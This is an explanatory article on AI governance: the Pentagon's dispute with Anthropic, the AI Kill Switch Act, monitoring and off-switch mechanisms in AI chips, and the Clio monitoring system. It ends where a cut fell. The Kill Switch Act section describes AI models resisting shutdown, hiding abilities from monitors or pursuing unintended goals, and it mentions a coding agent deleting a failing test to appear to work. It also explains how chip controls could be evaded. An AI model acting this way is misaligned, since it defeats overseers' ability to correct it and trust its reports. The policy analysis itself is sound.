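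For a while nobody objected to Anthropic's restrictions on autonomous warfare and surveillance. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in place of the restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but refused to drop those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written for. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, called these concerns "understandable" when they met on 24 February 2026, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon.

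Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a *supply chain risk*, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

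Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company, even on civilian work. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

### The fear of a remote switch

The Pentagon's reasons came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary. He wrote that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He was particularly alarmed that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in an operation abroad. Media reports in the court record identify that operation as the capture of Venezuela's president in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object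 to that use.

Anthropic answered with sworn evidence that it had no such switch. Its role ended when it handed over a finished model, after which it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. Claude Gov records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic can't read them and the scoring software can't block anything. The government offered no contrary evidence.

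The denial helped Anthropic in court, but it also shows how little the two restrictions could do. They existed only in a contract, so if an officer had used Claude to search millions of Americans' messages, Anthropic would have learned of it only if somebody told it.

### Two courts and two laws

On 27 August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in an order by Judge Rita Lin, decided almost every claim in Anthropic's favour. By then the government had largely dropped its argument about backdoor access and was claiming that it could not trust the company. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for public criticism, and had denied the company a hearing beforehand. The law the government relied on concerns sabotage and similar acts by an "adversary". Lin also doubted that the government's fear was genuine. On 4 March,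 the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal, and the government later discussed using Anthropic's new Mythos model for sensitive work. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute defended the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He argued that a military that depends on an AI supplier faces uncertainty if the supplier, whatever its motives, reserves control over lawful uses. This is a good reason for the military to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to forbid a contractor to use Claude for its civilian accounts, as Hegseth's announcement did.

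The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under another statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review such designations. The act covers anyone who might sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it to deny its function. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, explains how much the ruling depended on the majority's reading of two verbs. The majority took "manipulate" to mean arranging or controlling something skilfully and "deny" to mean declining to grant it, neither of which requires a bad motive.

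Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, reasoned that Anthropic could influence Claude even without a kill switch, because it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions that are "trapped in amber". According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, he had made the same point at the hearing in May, saying that AI would be totally different in three months, so it hardly mattered whether Anthropic could interfere with the present model. Katsas also rejected the free-speech claim because he thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

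Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She inferred from neighbouring words in the statute, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", that Congress meant deliberate and deceptive subversion. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and enforced them honestly. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label.

Katsas was right about the technology, since a developer without a remote switch can still train the next model to refuse certain orders, and the Pentagon's tests might not reveal it. But this is true of every company that sells AI to the Pentagon, so it can't explain why only Anthropic got the label. Anthropic differed in refusing the contract term, and the Pentagon could have dealt with that by ending the contract.

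The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

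### OpenAI keeps the connection

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified work. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but also listed things its models would not do, including mass surveillance of Americans and directing autonomous weapons. A few days later, after heavy criticism, OpenAI added explicit wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans.

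OpenAI said it could enforce these limits because the agreement covers only models running in the cloud, so the Pentagon does not get a copy to install on a drone. OpenAI keeps control of its safety software, can update the classifiers that check for forbidden uses, and has staff with security clearances working on the project. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater".

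That is probably too harsh about weapons but fair about surveillance. A drone that has lost its connection can't query a model in a distant data centre, so the cloud requirement rules out one important kind of autonomous weapon, but not a system that chooses targets in the data centre and sends them to the drone. Surveillance is harder for a classifier to recognise. A request to summarise ten thousand messages looks much the same whether the messages came from foreign soldiers or American protesters, and an analyst can leave out where they came from.

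Still, OpenAI has a connection to its model that Anthropic lacked. Isolating a model from its developer protects the Pentagon's secrets, prevents the developer from interfering during a battle, and keeps an intruder who breaks into the developer from reaching the military's copy. But the developer loses both oversight and leverage, because they depend on the same connection. If Claude Gov began to behave dangerously, or an official began to misuse it, only the Pentagon could notice and stop it. OpenAI could see and respond to a problem with a connected model, but the same connection would let it refuse an order that the Pentagon considered lawful.

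The Pentagon thus blacklisted Anthropic, which had no off switch, and signed an agreement with OpenAI, which kept something closer to one. If OpenAI's classifiers ever blocked a lawful military request, OpenAI would seem to fit the D.C. Circuit's definition at least as well as Anthropic did. The government apparently cared less about technical control than about whether the supplier accepted its authority.

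Some oversight could continue under isolation if someone other than the developer could provide it. An inspector general, who investigates a department from within but outside its ordinary chain of command, could read the risk scores that Claude Gov already records. This would not increase Anthropic's leverage, and the Pentagon would presumably see that as an advantage.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

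Some members of Congress want the government to have its own kill switch for AI. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed one in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed a serious cyber incident involving two of its most advanced models, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

The sponsors' draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing at market prices. It applies to a company that offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The secretary of homeland security would have to update these definitions within 90 days and every year afterwards, so both thresholds could change.

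Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. Within 15 days of learning about a "covered incident", they would have to report it. The secretary could also order a company to act once she or he had determined that an incident had occurred. Four kinds of event count, unless they happen during testing:

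- somebody or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the model down;
- the model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the damage reaches $100 million;
- the model conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

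The order could range from slowing the model down to shutting it off, and would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. Homeland Security would then check that it had, visiting if necessary. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day, and breaking the bill's other rules up to $2 million a day.

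A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of its being issued.

The U.S. House of Representatives received the bill on 23 July as H.R. 9917. If Congress does not pass it before the new members take their seats in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

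These powers could be valuable if a hosted model had started to resist its operators. The government could insist on a shutdown when the developer might hesitate to turn off its main source of income, but the order would be useless against a stolen copy.

### Using the act against a disfavoured company

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a measure against AI that can cause catastrophic harm, but the bill's triggers require much less. A coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its program appear to work is arguably pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Events like this are common, and the government would have examples from the companies' own incident reports.

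Suppose a secretary wanted to punish a developer for refusing a military contract. She could pick one of those incidents and order the company to suspend its main model. She would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, but would not need their agreement, and the same president appoints all three. If the company defied the order while she considered its appeal, it could be fined $100 million in five days. For a company that only just met the revenue threshold, 25 days of maximum fines would equal a year's income from the model.

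She could also order the suspension of any account, user or "use pattern" that she had identified as likely to break the law or even the company's terms of service. Those users need not have been involved in the incident that justified the order. A use pattern could be anything from an attempt to hack hospitals to the drafting of strike leaflets.

The bill does limit her power. Notice to users would make a secret shutdown difficult, and she would have to explain the incident and her decision to Congress. Judges could strike down an order that was out of proportion to the incident, but Anthropic's experience suggests that court review might take too long. On 11 March 2026, the company asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the Pentagon's designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused on 8 April, during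 what it called an active military conflict, because it saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The court had agreed to speed up the case but did not decide it until September, more than six months after Anthropic filed it. Anthropic could sell Claude to other customers in the meantime, whereas a company under a shutdown order might have no product left to sell.

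Congress could reduce the danger without making the switch useless in an emergency. As drafted, the bill sets no expiration date for an order. It could instead let the secretary act alone for the first few days, after which the order would lapse unless a judge, or several independent parties, approved an extension. A model that is copying itself has to be stopped within hours, but the government can usually prove its case within a week. The bill could also limit the order to the model involved in the incident and require an outside technical finding that the incident happened.

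### The power to block training

Amodei has asked Congress for a power that would apply earlier. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the government block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, but warned against overly broad regulatory powers. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the government should also be able to block risky training. He rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

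Blocking training harms no existing users, because the model does not exist yet. It also works before anyone can steal or publish the finished model, which a later shutdown cannot do. But the government would have to judge how dangerous a model will be before anybody can test it. An official who wanted to obstruct a company could do so more easily at that stage than after a real incident.

The proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has gained control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Sacks had already objected in September that companies don't need the government's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt,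 2026). Anthropic has since voluntarily delayed a training run, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). But a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival, which a law is supposed to prevent.

Other critics focus on Anthropic's interests. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that the company needs a small group of leading developers to keep its hold on the market. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, favours regulation but doesn't think a company that is ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares should design it.

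The charge has some merit. Anthropic can afford the lawyers and safety staff that a licensing process would demand, while a challenger that needed one very large training run to catch up might wait months for permission. But a rule about the largest training runs would first affect the companies that carry them out, including Anthropic. Amodei also seems unlikely to be seeking favours, since he is proposing to give this power to a government that is still defending its decision to blacklist his company.

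The critics have paid less attention to the opposite danger, that the government could use the power to control the companies. Officials might approve training quickly for developers who accept "all lawful uses" and slowly for those who don't, without refusing anybody. Because a model can fall behind within months, a few unexplained delays could be enough to change a company's mind about its restrictions.

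## Location checks, licences and off-switches in AI chips

A government that forbids a training run has to find out whether a company goes ahead with it. An order to a developer also doesn't stop other people from running a stolen model, or an open-weight model on their own machines. Training and running models both require chips, so some researchers want to build controls into the chips themselves.

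A *hardware-enabled mechanism* is a function in a chip or its firmware that reports on the chip's use or restricts it. *Firmware* is the built-in software that starts and manages a chip. Advanced AI chips such as Nvidia's H100 check the maker's signature on their firmware before running it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of governing AI through computing power on a four-step scale of readiness. From most to least ready, the ratings are "currently deployable", "near-term" (needs engineering but no fundamental research), "requires R&D" (plausible but lacks a working prototype) and "speculative". The table applies these ratings to four functions, starting with the one that gives the least power over a chip's owner.

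| Function | Output | Who holds the signing key | What a state gains | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | A maximum distance from a trusted server | The chip | A list of chips that haven't shown they are where they should be | Near-term in software, R&D if it must resist serious tampering |
| Workload report | The amount of computing, perhaps its type | The chip, but the maker signs the firmware that does the counting | Knowledge of who is training large models | Deployable in a cooperative cloud, R&D for a meter on the chip |
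| Expiring licence | Permission to run for a limited time | A regulator or the chip maker | Power to slow or stop a chip by not renewing | Near-term on existing security features, R&D against determined attackers |
| Embedded off-switch | The same permission, enforced by thousands of circuits | Whoever holds the private key that matches the public key wired into the chip | Power to stop a chip that the owner can hardly override | R&D |

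### Timing a chip's reply

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers buy chips in other countries and move them there. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes *location verification* as a leading proposal for enforcing these rules. Location verification means checking roughly where a chip is, usually by timing its replies to a trusted server.

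As in attestation, the server sends a random number and the chip signs it, which shows which chip replied. The server also times the exchange. The signal had to travel out and back in that time, which gives a limit:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply one millisecond after contacting it, the signal can have travelled at most 200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within about 100 kilometres of the server.

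If a smuggler had moved the chip to Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, the reply over fibre would have taken at least 26 milliseconds. An accomplice in Singapore could forward the server's request to Shenzhen, but that would not shorten the delay. To reply sooner, the smuggler would have to extract the private key from the chip and put it in a computer in Singapore, so the check depends on how well the chip protects its key.

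However, anyone can delay a chip's reply. A chip next door to the server could appear to be in Shenzhen by waiting 26 milliseconds before replying. Network congestion also delays replies, and a chip that is switched off does not reply at all. A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one could come from a chip at any distance, so an inspector would have to find out why it was slow, perhaps by visiting.

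The 100-kilometre figure also holds only if the signal went through ordinary fibre. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 kilometres per second, so a cautious inspector would allow for 150 kilometres. The result is less precise still because the chip takes time to compute its signature. If the computation takes half a millisecond, a chip in the same room as the server appears to be anywhere within 50 kilometres, or 75 at radio speed.

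Such a circle around Singapore includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia, so the check may not establish which country a chip is in, but export control often doesn't require that. Mainland China, including the island of Hainan, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so any reply within 10 milliseconds rules it out, even if the signal travels at radio speed. Ruling out China is harder near its border. If a data centre is 50 kilometres from China, a server next to the data centre would need a reply within a third of a millisecond, which may be less time than the chip needs to sign.

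Brass and Aarne, cited by Ansari, estimate that the system would need only a few dozen servers, which would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. They also think the H100's existing security features could support it.

Besides the distance, each check reveals which chip replied, when, and from what internet address. It reveals nothing about the model on the chip, the data or the users, so a dissident who uses a chatbot has little to fear from it. Foreign governments have more reason to object, because repeated checks on hundreds of thousands of chips would show the United States where other countries' AI data centres are and when large numbers of chips moved or went offline.

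### Reporting what a chip is doing

Detecting that a chip has joined a forbidden training run requires a report of its *workload*, the computing it carries out, because a location check shows only where the chip is. The H100 already has counters for its arithmetic operations, memory use, network traffic and power consumption. Firmware could read these counters at the end of each day, sign the totals with the chip's key and send them to a regulator.

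The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An H100 chip can perform up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might average 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 10,000 of them would cross the threshold after about 29 days. A regulator who received a daily total from every chip could see the threshold approaching and ask the owner what the chips were doing.

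The owner might answer that they were running a hundred small jobs, and the totals would look the same whether or not that was true. According to a RAND analysis cited by Ansari, a developer could in theory have disguised the training of BLOOM, an open-weight language model from 2022, as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. To detect this, the regulator would have to link reports from different jobs and perhaps different companies, just as developers have to link conversations to catch a careful hacker.

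Software can also estimate what kind of work a chip is doing. Classifiers using data on power consumption, network traffic, and core and memory use have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested them against users who disguise their work. Even among honest customers, if one job in a hundred is AI training and the classifier is wrong about one job in twenty, roughly five out of six alarms will be false.

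A cloud company can already collect such data from machines it owns, but it is much harder to build a meter that stays accurate when the chip's owner wants to cheat. Ansari considers the H100's counters the weakest basis for a meter because they were made for debugging and firmware can access them. A stronger design would put a second processor in a sealed case between the chip and the outside world, where it could examine everything that went in or out. It is not known how much this would slow the chip. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another four years before enough chips contained them.

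Even a perfect count of a chip's operations would not distinguish a model that designs medicines from one that designs poisons. Somebody would have to inspect the customer's work to find out, as with the Commerce Department's draft rule for cloud companies. The count is still useful to a state that wants to control who develops AI. If the state allowed only approved companies to train large models, the totals would help it find a group training an uncensored one.

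### Licences that expire

A chip with an *expiring licence* works only while it has a recent, signed permission. The chip produces a random number, which its owner sends to the licensing authority. The authority signs the number, and the owner returns the signed licence to the chip. The chip checks the signature and can then do a certain amount of work before it needs another licence.

In a scheme called Offline Licensing, which Ansari takes from a RAND report, a chip without a valid licence would drop to 1 per cent of its normal performance, so a day's calculation would take more than three months. The report compares this with Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features for customers who pay.

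In a location check, the chip signs a message with its private key and a server verifies the signature. Licensing reverses these roles, so the authority signs the licence with its private key and the chip verifies it. The authority can therefore stop a chip by withholding a new licence, without knowing where the chip is or being able to reach it. This is useful against thieves and smugglers, who would have to keep requesting licences, and just as useful to a state that wants concessions from a foreign company or government.

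A licence can also make a chip's operation depend on a location check. Brass and Aarne describe "region locking", in which a chip stops working if nobody can verify its location. A slow reply to the check could then disable the chip, rather than just lead to a question or an inspection. A network fault could shut down the computers of a hospital in Singapore even though its chips had never left the building.

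Companies could build a basic version on the security features that chips already have, but a version that resists a well-funded attacker needs more research. In their 2024 survey, Sastry and colleagues called remote enforcement through hardware highly speculative. Ansari thinks the main objection is political, because many states would refuse to depend on a foreign authority that could disable their chips.

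### An off-switch spread across the chip

A firmware licence can have a single point of failure, the licence check. The chip's owner can look for a flaw in the firmware, or disturb the voltage at the right moment to make the chip skip the check. If the attack depends on a software flaw, others can repeat it on thousands of chips. Petrie earlier proposed a firmware switch as the fastest option, but *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) recommends building the check into the circuits.

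Each chip would contain thousands of small *security blocks*, which work as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero.
2. Each block generates its own random number, and the chip sends these numbers to the authority, probably through the owner.
3. The authority signs a separate licence for each number.
4. Each block checks its licence with a public key wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block increases its allowance.
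5. Every operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops the part of the chip it controls.

The random numbers prevent an owner from reusing an old licence. Because the allowance starts at zero, unplugging a chip to steal it erases any permission it had left. Petrie chose a switch that needs regular approval because an "off" command might never reach a stolen chip in a shielded room without an internet connection.

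Every block also does a simple job that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right, so removing a block breaks that part of the chip. To use the chip without licences, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without disrupting their ordinary work, then do the same on the next chip. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or half a per cent.

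Thousands of blocks offer little protection against a design flaw they all share. Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block, including some that use no cryptography, so that one flaw would not unlock the whole chip. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough once engineers add defences against voltage attacks and attempts to learn the chip's secrets by measuring its power use. But the main version of Petrie's block stores only a public key, so it has no secret key to steal. Nobody has built the design, and it cannot be added to chips already in use.

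In Petrie's example, a million chips have 1,000 blocks each and every block needs two licences a day, so the licensing authority would have to issue two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. If the connection failed, the chips would stop when their allowances ran out, so he suggests making licences last for days and, in an emergency, carrying them to the data centre on a storage device.

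Anyone who stole the authority's private key could run the chips without limit, and if somebody destroyed every copy of the key, the chips would never work again. Petrie recommends keeping backups and requiring several parties to take part in signing. He leaves open who should decide which chips get a licence.

That decision matters more here than with a firmware licence, because the public key is part of the circuit and an update cannot replace it. This stops a thief or the chip maker from changing the key, but it also stops a lawful owner from doing so if a government seizes the authority and starts refusing licences to its critics. A country that ran its banks and hospitals on such chips would depend on the keyholder renewing consent every few days for as long as it used them.

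### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring the mildest of these controls, or a substitute for it. Members of both parties introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the US House of Representatives on 15 May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026, by 42 votes to none according to The Lobby News' bill tracker, *Chip Security Act*.

The act would require exporters to secure advanced chips with a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether the chips have been illegally diverted. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, lists three options: inspections of data centres, attestations by companies (presumably written assurances, not the cryptographic kind) and location signals sent by the chip. The Commerce Department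 would choose the mechanism, which need not be a function in the chip.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the March version is too weak because an owner who knows the date of a "periodic" inspection can move the chips beforehand, and because Commerce has a year to introduce the requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill. Rehman is a blogger without legal training, but the point about inspections is sound, and nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits for this reason. The bill has since become looser in at least one respect. The March text obliged Commerce to make a rule requiring reports when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries. An amendment dated 28 June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) says only that the rule "may include" such a requirement.

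Supporters of the bill point to a clause about stronger controls. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes the clause from a 2025 version. Under the clause, nobody may read the act as requiring mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing makes a chip stop or slow down outside an approved area). The group concludes that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the quoted words only rule out reading this act as requiring them. They don't stop Nvidia from building a kill switch, or another law from requiring one.

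The March 2026 version also has a rule for interpreting the required mechanisms, according to the summary in *Action Alert* (2026) by FDD Action, a group that lobbies on national security. Congress can still change the wording, and a real ban would have to bar all officials from requiring, requesting or using such a function.

Another part of the bill could lead to stronger controls, because Commerce would have to assess "enhanced" mechanisms and could then require them. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* reads the bill as asking officials to consider mechanisms that verify a chip's workload, reduce its performance or switch it off. If the clause on kill switches stays in the bill, Commerce would struggle to use this act to require mechanisms that slow chips or switch them off. The clause as quoted would not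 exclude workload reports, because a chip that reports what it is doing still works at full speed.

If the act became law in December 2026, the basic requirement would be due by December 2027 and the assessment by December 2028, and the Commerce Department could wait until December 2030 before requiring anything stronger. The March text would also let the department keep a register of the location and user of every advanced chip exported. Rehman wants to make the register compulsory because it could help to verify a future treaty, but foreign governments have reason to fear a US record of where their chips are.

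### The defence bill and Nvidia's private view

The act's sponsors want to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The act is one of three chip measures that lawmakers proposed adding to the bill. In July 2026, China denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In November, spying allegations surrounding Nvidia increased the pressure on Congress to act, according to *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (Reuters, 2026).

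On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). House Republicans then published a text of the defence bill. RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026) reports that the bill would cap shipments of certain chips to China at half the volume shipped to US customers, and refuse all licences to export the most advanced chips there. The article does not mention location checks.

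The chip industry opposes the Chip Security Act. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and one of the act's sponsors, said in November that Nvidia's own representatives had told him during technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it.

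Foster wants the bill to pass, so his memory of a private conversation is not strong evidence by itself. But it is consistent with Ansari's rating and with a product Nvidia already offers. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether it could prevent smuggling. A compulsory system that has to work against smugglers can fairly be called untested, but probably not infeasible.

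### Is a location check a backdoor?

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued publicly that kill switches and backdoors in chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile states, and would make customers abroad distrust American technology. He cited the Clipper chip as a warning. He also rejected the comparison with phones that owners can find or erase remotely, because those functions are optional and under the owner's control.

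The worry about customers was real. A few days earlier, on 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a less powerful chip designed to comply with American limits on sales to China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and said that American experts had called Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained either technology. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

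China also had a commercial reason to make the H20 look dangerous, since it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. Still, its regulator used an American bill as grounds for suspicion only eleven weeks after the bill was introduced, when it was far from becoming law.

The bill's supporters reply that a documented location check is not a backdoor, which is a hidden way around a machine's security. Everybody knows that the chip will sign a random number at a server's request, and the signature gives no one access to the owner's data. An intruder who broke into the server would learn where chips were but could not control them. Reber's strongest argument, that a built-in control is a target for attackers, therefore applies far more to licences and off-switches than to this check.

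The reply doesn't explain how a foreign buyer could know that the published function is the only one. A chip has billions of transistors, and its owner can't easily inspect them. The buyer also knows that Nvidia can sign new firmware and that the US government can put pressure on Nvidia. Both were true before anyone proposed a location check, so defeating the Chip Security Act would not remove this reason for distrust.

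### Widening the check with an update

A government could begin with a location check and require more later. The smallest extensions would need no change to the chip. Officials could have the server check more often, share the results with an intelligence agency, or add a country to the list of forbidden destinations, including for chips that had arrived there legally.

Adding workload reports would take a firmware update. An H100 already has the counters, so Nvidia, willingly or under orders, could sign firmware that added their totals to the chip's reply to the server. Owners might notice the longer replies if the format was public and the replies were not encrypted.

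An update could also turn the location check into an off-switch, though only the weaker kind that relies on firmware. Firmware helps manage a chip's speed and power, so a new version could slow the chip down whenever it had no recent proof of location. Ansari expects signed firmware and similar protections to deter ordinary companies, while better-funded groups might get past them with physical attacks. The off-switch would therefore work best against law-abiding owners, and it would not affect a smuggler who kept the chips offline and never installed the update.

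Honest owners could also refuse the update for a while, particularly in a data centre with no outside connection. But Nvidia might bundle the new function with urgent security fixes. Attestation also lets a chip sign a statement about its firmware along with its reply, so the government could instruct its servers to reject replies from chips with old firmware. An owner who declined the update would then fail the location check and look like a smuggler.

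A firmware update cannot add the embedded off-switch to a finished chip, because the switch needs thousands of extra circuits. A government that wanted it would have to require it in a new generation of chips and wait years for owners to replace the old ones. Buyers, rivals and legislators would have time to object, whereas they might get no warning of a firmware change.

Engineers could make a location check harder to extend to other uses by storing its program in permanent memory, which even the maker can't alter. But then nobody could fix a mistake in the program, and attackers would have the life of the chip to find one. Alternatively, the maker could publish the firmware's source code and let outside experts check that it compiles to firmware with the fingerprint the chip reports. This would reveal an unwelcome update but wouldn't prevent it.

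Inspections avoid the problem because they add no function to the chip that someone could later expand. Ansari rates them as deployable now, but they are labour-intensive, can't provide continuous monitoring and require the host country to let inspectors in. If Commerce chooses location signals because they are cheaper, foreign data centres will have a permanent connection to a server that the US government trusts.

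## Monitoring that reports patterns and not people

A daily count of a chip's operations shows a regulator how much computing took place but nothing about the people who used the chip. Developers can report on conversations in a similar way, by describing what large groups of users do without identifying them. If a safety team could work from such descriptions alone, the developer could delete the conversations, and a state would have far fewer records to demand.

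### How Clio works

The best-documented system of this kind is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues explain its design in *Clio* (2024). Suppose a nurse asks Claude to help her write to her hospital about unpaid overtime.

1. A small model reads the conversation and writes a short summary, such as "the user wants help with a letter about unpaid wages". Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details.
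2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then sorts them into groups.
3. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. A model arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can go from "employment advice" down to "letters about unpaid wages".
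6. Another model audits the descriptions and removes any group whose description contains private information.

Analysts see the descriptions and the counts. They can also compare groups by other attributes, such as the language of the conversation. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known subjects in 15 languages, then checked whether Clio sorted them under the right subjects. It did so for 94 per cent of them, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84 per cent on a second set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, which matter most to a safety team. The researchers think the drop was partly because Claude was evasive about such material, both when it wrote the test conversations and when it summarised them.

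Clio's developers tested it for leaks by running it on 5,000 real conversations and having a model rate the privacy of the text at each stage. About 10 per cent of the raw conversations contained information that could identify a person or a small organisation. This fell to about 1.5 per cent after the first summary, and the model found no such information in the final descriptions. The model had rated about 98 per cent of 1,237 test examples correctly, so it was a reasonable judge of accidental leaks, but the test did not include deliberate attempts to make Clio leak.

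### A deliberate attack

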